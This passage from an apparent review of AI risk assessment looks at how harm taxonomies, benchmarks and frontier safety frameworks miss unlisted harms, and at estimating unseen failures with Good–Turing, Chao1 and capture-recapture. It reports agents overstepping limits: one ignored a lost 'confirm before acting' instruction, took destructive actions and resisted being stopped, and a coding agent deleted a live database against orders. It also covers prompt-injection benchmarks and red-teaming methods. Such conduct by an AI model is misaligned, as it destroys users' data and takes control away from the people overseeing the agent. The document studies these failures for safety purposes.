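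The review also describes a failure that has already happened in real use but that none of the 40 benchmarks tests for. When an agent's working memory fills up, its software summarises the earlier text, and the summary can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". In at least one incident, an agent took destructive actions after this happened and resisted attempts to stop it. Memory is a named category, and seven of the benchmarks focus on it, but the six devoted to it simulate attacks, such as planting false information.

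Li, Fung and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Claude Opus 4.6 was among the safest models on a benchmark where users asked for harmful tasks, but on another, where attackers hid instructions in the agent's data, every attack on it succeeded. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on the first benchmark and the safest on the second. A good score on one named risk was a poor guide even to other named risks, and there is little reason to expect it to be a better guide to omitted ones.

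*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) directly compares public reports with one benchmark. The registry has 487 records of agent failures, attacks and security demonstrations. Of these, 92 are failures with no attacker involved, and 87 of those caused real harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything.

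Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, compared their registry with only one benchmark, InjecAgent. All 1,054 InjecAgent cases include an attacker's hidden instruction. Li, Fung and colleagues tested 12 models on 50 of these cases, and ten of the models fell for none. That result is encouraging for one kind of attack, but it doesn't show whether agents will delete databases unprompted, and InjecAgent's designers never claimed that it would. Other benchmarks do cover failures without an attacker. By the review's count, 14 of the 40 benchmarks mainly test pressures built into a task or an agent's own tendencies.

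### What incident counts leave out

News interest heavily influences which incidents get into a database. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a count of 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database, about four per incident. Counting incidents instead of reports stops a famous case from counting many times, but it still misses cases that no one reported. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence or the loss of a skill, may never produce an event for a journalist to describe. For this reason, Jiao and colleagues warn that their figures don't show that sexualisation is a bigger problem for children than dependence. Personal accounts can miss other kinds of harm. Over 70 percent of the Reddit posts in *Move Fast and Mend Things* described harm to the person writing, and harms to society rarely appeared.

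A few active publishers can also shift the overall figures. Of the 336 records in Kumar and colleagues' main group, 75 came from a single security researcher's website. Removing the ten largest sources raised the share of records in which real harm occurred from 24 percent to 40 percent.

Researchers' rules for selecting incidents matter just as much. Intentional abuse caused 15 percent of the incidents in *RealHarm*, whereas malicious use contributed to 40 percent of those that Li, Bickersteth and colleagues studied. One likely reason is that *RealHarm* accepted only published conversations with a chatbot, and a deepfake scam doesn't produce one. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues left out the OECD's incident monitor because software compiles it automatically and it defines incidents more broadly. That monitor supplied 86 percent of the incidents about children.

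The largest gap in incident databases is that they don't record what share of cases people report or how many people use each system. A researcher needs both numbers to estimate risk from reports. Suppose a database has 100 reports of fraud with a voice-cloning tool and 5 of emotional dependence on a companion chatbot. If people report one fraud in 10 but only one case of dependence in 1,000, the true numbers are 1,000 and 5,000, so dependence is the more common harm. But if the voice tool has a million users and the chatbot has 100 million, the rates are 1 case per 1,000 users for fraud and 1 per 20,000 for dependence, so fraud has the higher rate. Without these numbers, the 5 reports establish that dependence happens and belongs in taxonomies, but they are almost no help in estimating how common it is.

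Successful prevention also goes unrecorded because, as Kumar and colleagues note, people seldom report the controls that worked. When a developer fixes only the harms named in a taxonomy, the omitted harms make up a larger share of the remaining incidents even if they are no more common than before. A high share of omitted harms in an incident database may therefore partly reflect how well testing worked on the named ones.

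## Estimating and searching for harms nobody has listed

A record of failures contains some evidence about the failures missing from it. A longer search will probably add few new types if nearly every type has occurred many times, but there are probably others that haven't occurred yet if many have occurred only once. Biologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species a survey missed, and software testers use it to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. Red teams could use the same formulas, but a shared harm taxonomy can bias these estimates too.

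### The chance that the next failure is new

Suppose a red team sorts N failures into types, and f₁ of the types occur exactly once. The missing mass is the total probability of all the types that have not occurred yet, which is also the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. The Good–Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / N.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while trying to break German Enigma ciphers, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts. To see why the formula works, we can remove one failure from the record and treat it as the next to arrive. It is new only if no other recorded failure has the same type. Doing this for each of the N failures gives f₁ new ones, a share of f₁/N.

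If a team has found 500 failures, with 12 types that occur once and six that occur twice, the missing mass is 12/500, or 2.4 percent. This is a share of failures, not of attempts. If the team needed 10,000 attempts to find them, the chance that the next attempt will produce a new type of failure is 12/10,000, or 0.12 percent.

The estimate can be quite far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies Good–Turing to facts in training data, gives a guarantee that holds for any set of probabilities. With a confidence of 1 − γ, the error is at most

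1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N).

For 500 failures and 95 percent confidence, the guaranteed margin of error is 23 percentage points, so the team can only be sure that the missing mass is below about 25 percent. The real error is usually much smaller, because the guarantee has to cover the worst case.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the missing mass accurately, relative to its size, for every possible set of probabilities. Good–Turing works well when there is a long tail of rare types, and fails when each type is, say, half as likely as the one before. Nobody knows which pattern AI harms follow.

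### How many types are missing

The Chao1 estimator gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen types. If f₂ is the number of types that occur exactly twice,

unseen types ≥ f₁² / (2f₂).

In the example, this is 144/12, so at least about 12 types are missing. The formula comes from assuming that all types are equally likely, with an average of λ occurrences each in a sample of this size. Then f₁ is λ times the number of unseen types, and 2f₂ is λ times f₁. Substituting λ = 2f₂/f₁ into the first relation gives the formula. If some types are rarer than others, the rare ones are more likely to be missing, so the true number of unseen types is higher than the formula gives.

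Chao1 is more sensitive to small changes than Good–Turing. If 15 types had occurred once and four twice, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass would rise only from 2.4 to 3 percent, but the Chao1 estimate of the minimum number of unseen types would rise from 12 to 28.

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, illustrate both estimates with a language model. They asked it 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States and grouped the answers by meaning. Three answers came up once each, two came up twice each and one came up eight times. The estimated missing mass is therefore 3/15, or 20 percent, and the Chao1 estimate is 9/4, or 2.25 unseen answers.

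The illustration assumes that the model had 21 other possible answers, each with a probability of 1 percent. The Good–Turing estimate was very close to the true missing mass of 21 percent, while Chao1 estimated only about a ninth of the number of missing answers. A red team could similarly underestimate the number of unseen types if it reads "at least 12 unseen types" as "about 12".

Vipulanandan and colleagues also propose a correction that moves the estimate toward 50 percent when one-off answers make up most of a small sample. In this example, it changed the estimate from 20 percent to 20.4 percent. Across 360 experiments with artificial data and text, the correction made estimates steadier mainly in small samples with many rare items, and a red team's failures often form such a sample.

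These methods can also estimate what a model knows but hasn't shown. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) used a version of Good–Turing and concluded that models typically expressed only 20 to 50 percent of their estimated knowledge. Including the unseen knowledge changed the ranking of some models. A ranking by harms found might change in the same way if unseen harms were included, but the paper did not count harms.

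### What Good–Turing needs from a red team

First, the types must come from the failures rather than from a fixed list. If graders sort the 500 failures into AILuminate's 12 categories, each category will probably contain several failures. If so, no type will have occurred only once, and the estimated missing mass will be zero. It would be zero even if the list were incomplete, because the graders had nowhere to record a new type.

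Even without a fixed list, the estimate depends on how finely graders divide the failures. If they split one type with ten failures into ten types with one failure each, f₁ rises from 12 to 22 and the estimated missing mass from 2.4 to 4.4 percent. This is a form of partition dependence that involves no psychological error. Graders need to choose a level of detail before they count and keep to it.

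Good–Turing also assumes that each failure is an independent, random draw from the same source. Red-teamers instead tend to repeat and adapt whatever works. If the team adds 500 minor variations on one successful attack, N doubles and f₁ stays at 12, so the estimated missing mass falls to 1.2 percent even though the team hasn't looked for new kinds of failure. Counting each attack and its variations as one failure would help.

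Even with random draws, the estimate would describe only what this team would find next with the same methods. It would not forecast real incidents, because users behave differently and a more skilled attacker may reach failures that the team would never find.

Finally, the counts ignore severity. A new type of failure adds one to f₁ whether it is a rude joke or help with a biological weapon. The 2011 work on optimal discovery uses a version of the formula that counts only items of interest, so a team could apply it to severe failures alone. If one of the 12 types that occurred once was severe, the missing mass for severe types would be estimated at 1/500, or 0.2 percent. An estimate based on one failure is very rough, and it doesn't measure how severe the unseen failures would be.

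### Two teams and their overlap

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between separate searches. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and then see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. In software inspection, as Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, each inspector's list of defects takes the place of a catch. If two teams find n₁ and n₂ faults, with m in common,

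estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose Team A finds 40 faults in an AI system, Team B finds 30, and 12 faults are on both lists. Team A has found 12 of Team B's 30 faults, or 40 percent. If Team B's faults are a fair sample, Team A has found about 40 percent of all the faults, so the total is about 100. The teams have found 58 different faults between them, so about 42 remain.

Now suppose both teams work from the same taxonomy, which covers 60 of the 100 faults, so neither team looks for the other 40. Team A finds 40 of the 60, Team B finds 30, and by chance 20 of the faults they find are the same.

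| | Separate searches | Same taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that Team A finds | 40 | 40 |
| Faults that Team B finds | 30 | 30 |
| Faults in common | 12 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 60 |
| Different faults found | 58 | 50 |
| Estimated number remaining | 42 | 10 |
| *True number remaining* | *42* | *50* |

With the shared taxonomy, the formula gives an accurate total for the named faults but omits the rest. The greater overlap makes the search look nearly complete, although half the faults are still unfound. A shared list therefore biases the correction as well as the original count.

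Capture-recapture has a standard adjustment for small samples, known as Chapman's estimator:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

It gives 97 for the separate searches and 60 for the shared taxonomy, so it doesn't help with this problem.

Giving the teams different categories causes the opposite error. If Team A looks mainly for fraud and Team B mainly for privacy leaks, they might find only four of the same faults, and the estimated total would be 300. If they found none of the same faults, the original formula would divide by zero. Briand and colleagues note both effects among software inspectors, who find more of the same defects when they collaborate and fewer when they specialise.

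Overlap can also be too high because some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 50 easy faults and 50 hard ones, and two independent teams each find 60 percent of the easy faults and 10 percent of the hard ones. Each team finds 35 faults, and on average they have 18.5 in common. The estimated total is then about 66 instead of 100, even though neither team has seen a list.

### Allowing for dependence

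We can't tell from the counts how far the searches depended on each other. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) makes this point about surveys of hidden populations, such as people who use drugs or victims of trafficking. Without further assumptions, the number of people that every survey missed could be almost anything.

One option is to report a range. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the usual formula from an odds ratio, k, which compares Team B's odds of finding a fault that Team A found with its odds of finding one that Team A missed. If a is the number of faults that only Team A found and b is the number that only Team B found,

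faults remaining = k × a × b / m.

Independent teams have k = 1. With the shared taxonomy, a is 20, b is 10 and m is 20, so assuming k = 1 gives 10 remaining faults, while k = 5 gives the true number, 50. An organiser who thinks k could be anywhere between 1 and 5 should report a range of 10 to 50 remaining faults. The organiser still has to choose the limits for k, but readers can see how much the estimate depends on them.

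Using different language models as the two teams doesn't guarantee independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) studied whether pairs of models fail together and give the same wrong answer. On one simple measure, greater difference between two models' outputs was mildly associated with more shared failures. Two models that write quite differently could therefore still miss the same harms.

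### Experience from software inspection

Software engineers have compared these estimates with known totals, which red teams can't normally do. Briand and colleagues used experiments in which professionals at a NASA centre searched requirements documents that each contained 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The best results generally came from a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

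*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also reports that the method gives underestimates because inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. A correction based on past experience improved the estimates. A red team could try the same if it had earlier tests with a known total, but that total would be hard to establish for harms nobody has listed.

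An inaccurate estimate can still lead to a better decision. According to a review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite, inspections find only 57 percent of defects on average, yet companies rarely inspect a document again. In simulations with two inspectors, Chapman's estimator led to better decisions about whether to reinspect than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the idea to software tests by large groups of outside workers. In its example, six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs. Seven of these bugs appear in only one batch, and two appear in exactly two. The predicted total is 24 bugs, which suggests that the workers have found only half. Chao1 gives almost the same total, since it estimates the number of unseen bugs as 7²/(2 × 2), or about 12.

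It is less clear how often capture-recapture works outside experiments. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most of the software research had evaluated the methods, and that the field needed more experience applying them.

### Experience from fuzzing

A fuzzer tests software by generating huge numbers of inputs and recording what happens. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and the behaviour it triggers, such as the path taken through the code, as that animal's species. The Good–Turing method then estimates the chance that the next input will trigger a behaviour not yet seen.

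Böhme tested this on six security-critical programs, using 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The estimates had reasonably low bias and improved as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging for red teaming because the fuzzer, AFL, adapts its search to what it has already found, as red teamers do, and this adaptation breaks the assumption of random sampling.

But a fuzzer can try millions of inputs, and a computer can tell exactly whether two of them took the same path, while a red team may have a few hundred failures that people sort by judgment. In Briand and colleagues' data, two people had to merge the inspectors' lists because the same defect could appear in several places and under different descriptions. Deciding whether two harmful conversations show the same fault is probably harder.

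*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that even when fuzzing finds no errors, Good–Turing gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one. The first error would be a new kind of behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general. The limit covers only errors that the tool can detect.

### What a clean result can show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much an AI test with no harmful responses should change someone's beliefs. Suppose the harm rate is either p or half of p. After n independent prompts with no harm, the odds in favour of the higher rate should be multiplied by

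[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

AdvBench has 520 prompts. Suppose the rate of harmful responses is either p or half of p. If p is 1 percent, 520 clean responses cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. If p is 0.1 percent, they cut the odds by a factor of only 1.3. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean responses would not cut the odds in half.

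For an omitted harm, the result can provide no evidence. Kaur's general formula replaces the two harm rates with the test's chances of detecting harm in a dangerous system and in an acceptable one. If graders never flag the harm, both chances are zero, so the odds stay the same however many prompts the testers use. Kaur suggests improving detection to make rare harms feasible to test for, and testing for omitted harms has to start with that improvement.

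### Searching without a fixed list

Estimates can suggest that a taxonomy is missing harms, but someone still has to find them. A simple approach is free reporting, in which testers, before seeing any categories, describe in their own words anything that troubled them. Other people then group the reports and compare the groups with the taxonomy. Reports that don't fit any existing category are candidates for new ones.

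Testers could write free-form reports first, then use the taxonomy in a second round so that they don't miss familiar harms. The case for this order is mostly indirect, as it is for experts' private lists. Free-form reports would have given OpenAI's testers a place to record their unease about the GPT-4o update. But such reports take longer to sort, and two people may describe the same fault so differently that it looks like two faults.

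Some companies already look for harms that their policies don't cover. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes some exercises that target known policy violations and others that explore areas without a clear policy. Staff then decide whether each example falls under an existing policy or needs a new one, so an example that breaks no rule can still affect later tests.

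At Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues first consider what a system can do, where people will use it and what damage could follow. When newer models seemed more persuasive, they connected one to speech software to see whether it could run a scam by voice. Fraud is on most harm lists, but written prompts about fraud would not have tested for voice scams.

A developer can also start from real conversations, using software to group them by similarity without choosing the groups in advance. Reviewers then read samples from each group and name it. This could have shown that *STAR*'s red-teamers rarely asked for advice, although such requests were common in the conversations that users flagged.

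Clustering can miss harms too. A rare harm can go unnoticed in a large group of harmless conversations, and a conversation may look normal when the victim is someone other than the user. The developer also needs permission to analyse what people write. Above all, the method finds harms only after people have started using the system.

Organisers can use Good–Turing estimation to decide where to search next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* uses it to estimate which source is most likely to produce something new. If crowdworkers have found 200 failures, including four types seen only once, and nurses have found 50, including five such types, the estimated chance that the next failure will be a new type is 2 percent for the crowdworkers and 10 percent for the nurses. The next tests should therefore go to the nurses.

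Automated red teams can also search for new attacks, but a new attack does not necessarily reveal a new harm. OpenAI trained a model to attack in ways that differed from its earlier attempts, while a separate model suggested the goals, such as getting advice on stealing a car. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores novelty by how much an attack differs from known examples. Its coverage score counts how many of six preset threat categories the attacks trigger, so a red team can get a perfect score and still miss every harm outside those six.

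### Abstractive red teaming

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), a team in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried to find unexpected failures before release. They searched for categories of ordinary requests that often lead a model to break a written rule. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Real users are more likely to run into a failure found this way than one found by searching for exact prompts. Anthropic published a summary of the work in March 2026.

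The rules were 12 principles from an older version of the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, including "The assistant should not be sexist." The search then had four parts:

1. One model proposes categories, after training on descriptions of 1.4 million publicly available user requests.
2. Another model writes realistic requests that fit each category.
3. The model under test answers them.
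4. A scoring model rates how badly each answer breaks one of the principles.

Rahn and colleagues tried two ways to improve the categories. One used reinforcement learning to train the first model to propose higher-scoring categories. The other collected the worst answers so far, asked a language model what the requests behind them had in common, and tested variations on that description. For comparison, they picked categories at random, which is a little like simulating ordinary use. Each method could send the tested model up to 102,400 requests.

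The table shows the average score of the worst category that each method found for GPT-4.1-Mini. Higher scores mean worse violations.

| Principle | Random search | Reinforcement learning | Repeated revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both methods beat random search in every setting that Rahn and colleagues tested, and repeated revision usually needed fewer requests to find bad categories. The scores have no natural unit and are comparable only within a row, so they can't be converted into a rate of harm. The same model guided the search and scored the final categories, so the search may have exploited some of the model's mistakes.

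The published examples show that many of the failures were real. The searches covered seven models, and Rahn and colleagues filtered out requests that openly asked for bad behaviour. When users asked for ideas for grey-market (unofficial but legal) car businesses, Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes such as staging accidents for insurance fraud. When asked in Russian about the drawbacks of Paris, Claude 3.5 Haiku often complained about "aggressive migrants". Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an essay about the Spring Festival that included fond memories of its own childhood in China.

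These failures arose in unforeseen situations, but each broke one of the 12 principles that the researchers had chosen beforehand, so none was an unforeseen kind of harm. A developer who tests for racism with openly racist requests would probably never think of travel advice in Russian, so the method fills an important gap in testing for a named harm. It can't usefully score a harmful answer that breaks none of the principles, although a broad principle against unethical behaviour may catch some harms that aren't specifically named.

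The researchers could replace the 12 principles with one broad question, such as whether an answer could hurt anyone. The scoring model would then rely on what it had learned to recognise as harmful, which is still a kind of list but is harder to inspect. Because the training data included only the first message of each conversation, the search is also unlikely to find harms that build up over weeks of use.

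### Leaving probability for unknown categories

No search will find every harm, so a risk estimate should keep some probability for harms that nobody has named. That probability can come from experts' estimates, corrected for question wording as described earlier, or from the record of failures.

The statistician Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model gives each category a range. If a category has n of the N failures on record, its probability lies between

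n / (N + s) and (n + s) / (N + s),

where s is a small number, usually 1 or 2. The calculation adds s imaginary failures, and the range runs from none of them belonging to the category to all of them. For the person who recalled five incidents, two of them in the catch-all, Walley's model with s = 2 gives the catch-all 2/7 to 4/7. The range is the same whether the list has five categories or ten, because the number of categories does not appear in the formula.

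The model is less useful for a catch-all category that is still empty. After 500 failures, its upper limit for everything new is 2/502, or 0.4 percent, compared with 2.4 percent from Good–Turing. The model's formula does not use the 12 types that occurred only once, which are the best evidence that more types are missing.

When someone adds a newly discovered harm to a risk estimate, the probabilities of the known harms must shrink to keep the total at 1. Reverse Bayesianism, a theory by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, keeps the ratios between the old categories the same. Suppose a developer thinks the next incident will be fraud with probability 0.50, self-harm with 0.30 and a privacy leak with 0.20. An AI agent then deletes a database, and the developer assigns this new category a probability of 0.10. The other three shrink by a tenth, to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The theory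 doesn't determine how much probability the new category should get.

A developer who had kept a catch-all could take the 0.10 from it and leave the named harms' probabilities unchanged, but this would lower the estimated chance of further surprises just after one had occurred. A Good–Turing estimate would rise instead. If the 501st failure is of a new type, the estimated missing mass goes from 12/500 to 13/501, or from 2.4 to 2.6 percent.

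Keeping the ratios fixed is also wrong if the new harm was already in the data under another name. Suppose the developer's probabilities came from 200 incidents, with 100 filed under fraud, 60 under self-harm and 40 under privacy leaks. If 40 of the "fraud" cases turn out to be deleted databases, fraud should fall from 0.50 to 0.30 and deletions should get 0.20, while self-harm stays at 0.30 and privacy leaks at 0.20.

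## How safety rules treat risks outside their lists

Leaving some probability for unknown harms only helps if the people who decide on a release have to take it into account. Most rules for advanced AI models instead start from a list. For each named risk, a company sets a threshold, tests whether the model has reached it and makes someone responsible for acting on the result. The rule then has roughly this form:

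release if r₁ < t₁ and r₂ < t₂ and … and rₙ < tₙ,

where each r is the measured level of a named risk and each t is its threshold. An omitted risk does not appear in the rule, so the decision is the same as if its level were zero.

Naming a risk in a safety framework can affect how a company develops its models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, it concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later,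 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that this finding and a separate incident had added urgency to OpenAI's work on monitoring and containing models during training. Without a cybersecurity category, OpenAI would have had no threshold to compare the results with.

### What the current rules name

The EU's AI Act places special obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies four "systemic risks" that signatories must assess. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also have their own rules for severe risks. The latest are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

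| Named risk | EU Code | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Research only | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No | Yes (exploratory) | No |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Mostly research | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Under loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |

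"No" means the document sets no separate threshold for the risk, though the company may still work on it elsewhere. Anthropic, for instance, also has a usage policy and a research programme on AI's effects on society.

If a model reaches none of the capability levels listed in Google DeepMind's framework, the company treats its risk as acceptable for further development and release. It reasons that such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute much to serious harm. That follows only if the list covers every important route to serious harm. Google's other safety practices may still restrict the model, but under this framework an unlisted risk is acceptable by default.

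### The EU Code's search for other risks

Of these documents, the EU Code has the most detailed procedure for finding risks outside its list. A company must compile possible risks under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, public mental health, concentration of power and animal welfare. The company must also consider serious incidents, near misses and information from the EU's AI Office. The Code suggests methods such as expert panels and interviews with ordinary people.

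The company then decides which of these risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. These criteria can exclude serious harms. Fake nude images are among the Code's examples, but a company could argue that they are not specific to advanced models, since much weaker models can make them too.

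For each risk that passes this filter, the company develops scenarios, runs tests, and estimates probability and severity. It must define measurable capability levels for the four specified risks. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if such levels don't suit the risk, so a risk can qualify even if nobody has a good test for it.

The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but only as part of evaluating each risk the company has already identified. Someone testing a model's hacking skills might discover a different harm, but the Code requires no separate test for harms outside the identified risks. The company must also judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, and it could allow for unknown risks in that judgment, although the Code gives no method for doing so.

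The list can change. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may propose updates as risks change. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter also wanted a way to make emergency updates. They asked for a foresight unit too, because at the AI Office it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". An unlisted risk may therefore be no one's responsibility at the regulator either.

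### How companies change their lists

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 company policies that provide for updates. These updates can remove risks from a policy's list as well as add them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It described this list as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a dedicated workstream to look for "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version has no such workstream. OpenAI still uses a broad assessment to choose its categories and reviews the framework at least once a year, but it now fully tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

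- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for AI to cause the harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is felt at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it from following.

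These criteria help OpenAI focus on a few extreme dangers. But nobody can describe how an unknown risk would cause harm, and there may be no good test yet for a newly discovered one. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence, will often fail the last criterion.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It still tests whether its models refuse dangerous requests about weapons. It removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. A year later, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. The new framework covers harmful manipulation, so the legal requirements seem to have brought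 back, at least on paper, much of a category that OpenAI's own criteria had excluded.

Anthropic also changed its list in October 2024. It added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development, and it decided that a model's ability to replicate itself would prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. Its current policy requires a public Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain how Anthropic chose the catastrophic risks it assessed and give an overall assessment. The report lets outsiders question that choice, though it will not reveal unknown risks.

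### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear regulation

Nuclear engineers have worked with incomplete lists for decades. They estimate a reactor's risk by adding up the probabilities of different accident sequences, using fault trees and similar methods. In its guidance NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in these estimates. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty concerns how to represent a process, such as an operator's response to an alarm. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the assessment leaves out. A draft of the guidance includes in this third kind both phenomena that nobody has recognised and known factors that analysts have no agreed method for assessing.

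Analysts can screen out a known risk, which means leaving it out of the detailed model only after showing that it is too small to matter. One way to show this is a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst case.

Suppose the limit for a reactor is 10 core-damage accidents per 100,000 years of operation, and the modelled accidents add up to 2, but the model omits extreme floods. If such a flood happens at most once in a million years, and analysts assume that every one damages the core, floods add at most 0.1. This brings the total to at most 2.1, so the analysts can leave floods out. If a flood could happen once in 10,000 years, the same assumption would add 10 and bring the total to 12. The analysts would then have to study floods properly, or the operator would have to strengthen the plant.

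Nobody can put an upper limit on a risk they haven't thought of, so nuclear safety also relies on protections that work against many causes. A safety margin is the gap between the conditions engineers expect and those the plant can withstand. A containment building designed for much higher pressure than expected may hold regardless of what caused the pressure to rise. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, such as the metal casing around the fuel, the reactor vessel and the containment building, so that one failure does not lead straight to disaster. Engineers can use both approaches without estimating the probability of unknown risks. NRC guidance also recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action, which can reveal risks the analysis missed once a plant is running.

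Defence in depth depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If each of three independent layers fails one time in 10, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If a shared cause also disables all three one time in 100, the chance of total failure is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011,

or 11 times as high. The cable fire at Browns Ferry was a shared cause of this kind.

Some engineers prefer to quantify unknown risks. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, propose probabilistic margins for complex systems such as spacecraft and reactors. A simple version for the hypothetical reactor would reserve 4 of its 10 permitted accidents for unknown causes, leaving no more than 6 for the modelled accidents. Choosing the size of that reserve raises the same difficulties as any other estimate of unseen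 harms.

### Applying these methods to AI

Screening would change how developers justify leaving risks out of their tests. A company could reasonably omit voice scams if its product had no audio and no way to connect to speech software. Lacking a good test would not be reason enough, because that is not evidence of how large the risk is. Under OpenAI's measurability criterion, by contrast, a potentially severe risk can be left off the main list simply because it is hard to measure.

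The EU Code requires a safety margin that allows for problems such as tests that underestimate a model's abilities and safeguards that fail. But a company normally needs to measure a risk before it can apply a margin. For example, if hacking becomes dangerous at a score of 80, the company can act at 60. An omitted harm has no score, so this margin protects against it only if the harm depends on the same hacking ability.

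Many AI developers use several layers of protection. They may train a model to refuse harmful requests, run a classifier on its outputs and monitor accounts for misuse. If all three use the same taxonomy, they share a weakness, like the neighbouring cables at Browns Ferry, and a harm the taxonomy omits could get through all of them.

Other safeguards depend less on a list of harms. An agent with read-only access cannot delete a database, even if no one thought of that harm. A staged release exposes fewer people to whatever the tests missed. The EU Code suggests staged access, and OpenAI includes limited permissions and human approval among its possible safeguards.

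Many different reactor accidents lead to the same few physical outcomes, so one strong containment building can protect against accidents whose causes nobody foresaw. AI harms are more varied. For example, restricting an agent's permissions doesn't protect a patient who follows bad medical advice. AI developers therefore probably need to search for omitted harms more actively than reactor designers do.

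### Open duties and closed lists

Companies can reasonably object that a duty to look for "any other serious risk" is vague. Two honest companies might do the same search and list different risks, and a regulator would struggle to show that either had searched badly. Anthropic began moving away from evaluations specified in advance in 2024 because they might miss emerging risks or be too cautious. It now relies more on written arguments that a model is safe, but concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

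Open duties can also take a lot of time. The EU Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a single team that evaluated ten extra risks one after another would need 200 business days. More frequent testing isn't necessarily better. Anthropic used to require comprehensive assessments every three months, but extended the period to six months after finding that the shorter one left its teams less time for thorough tests and better methods.

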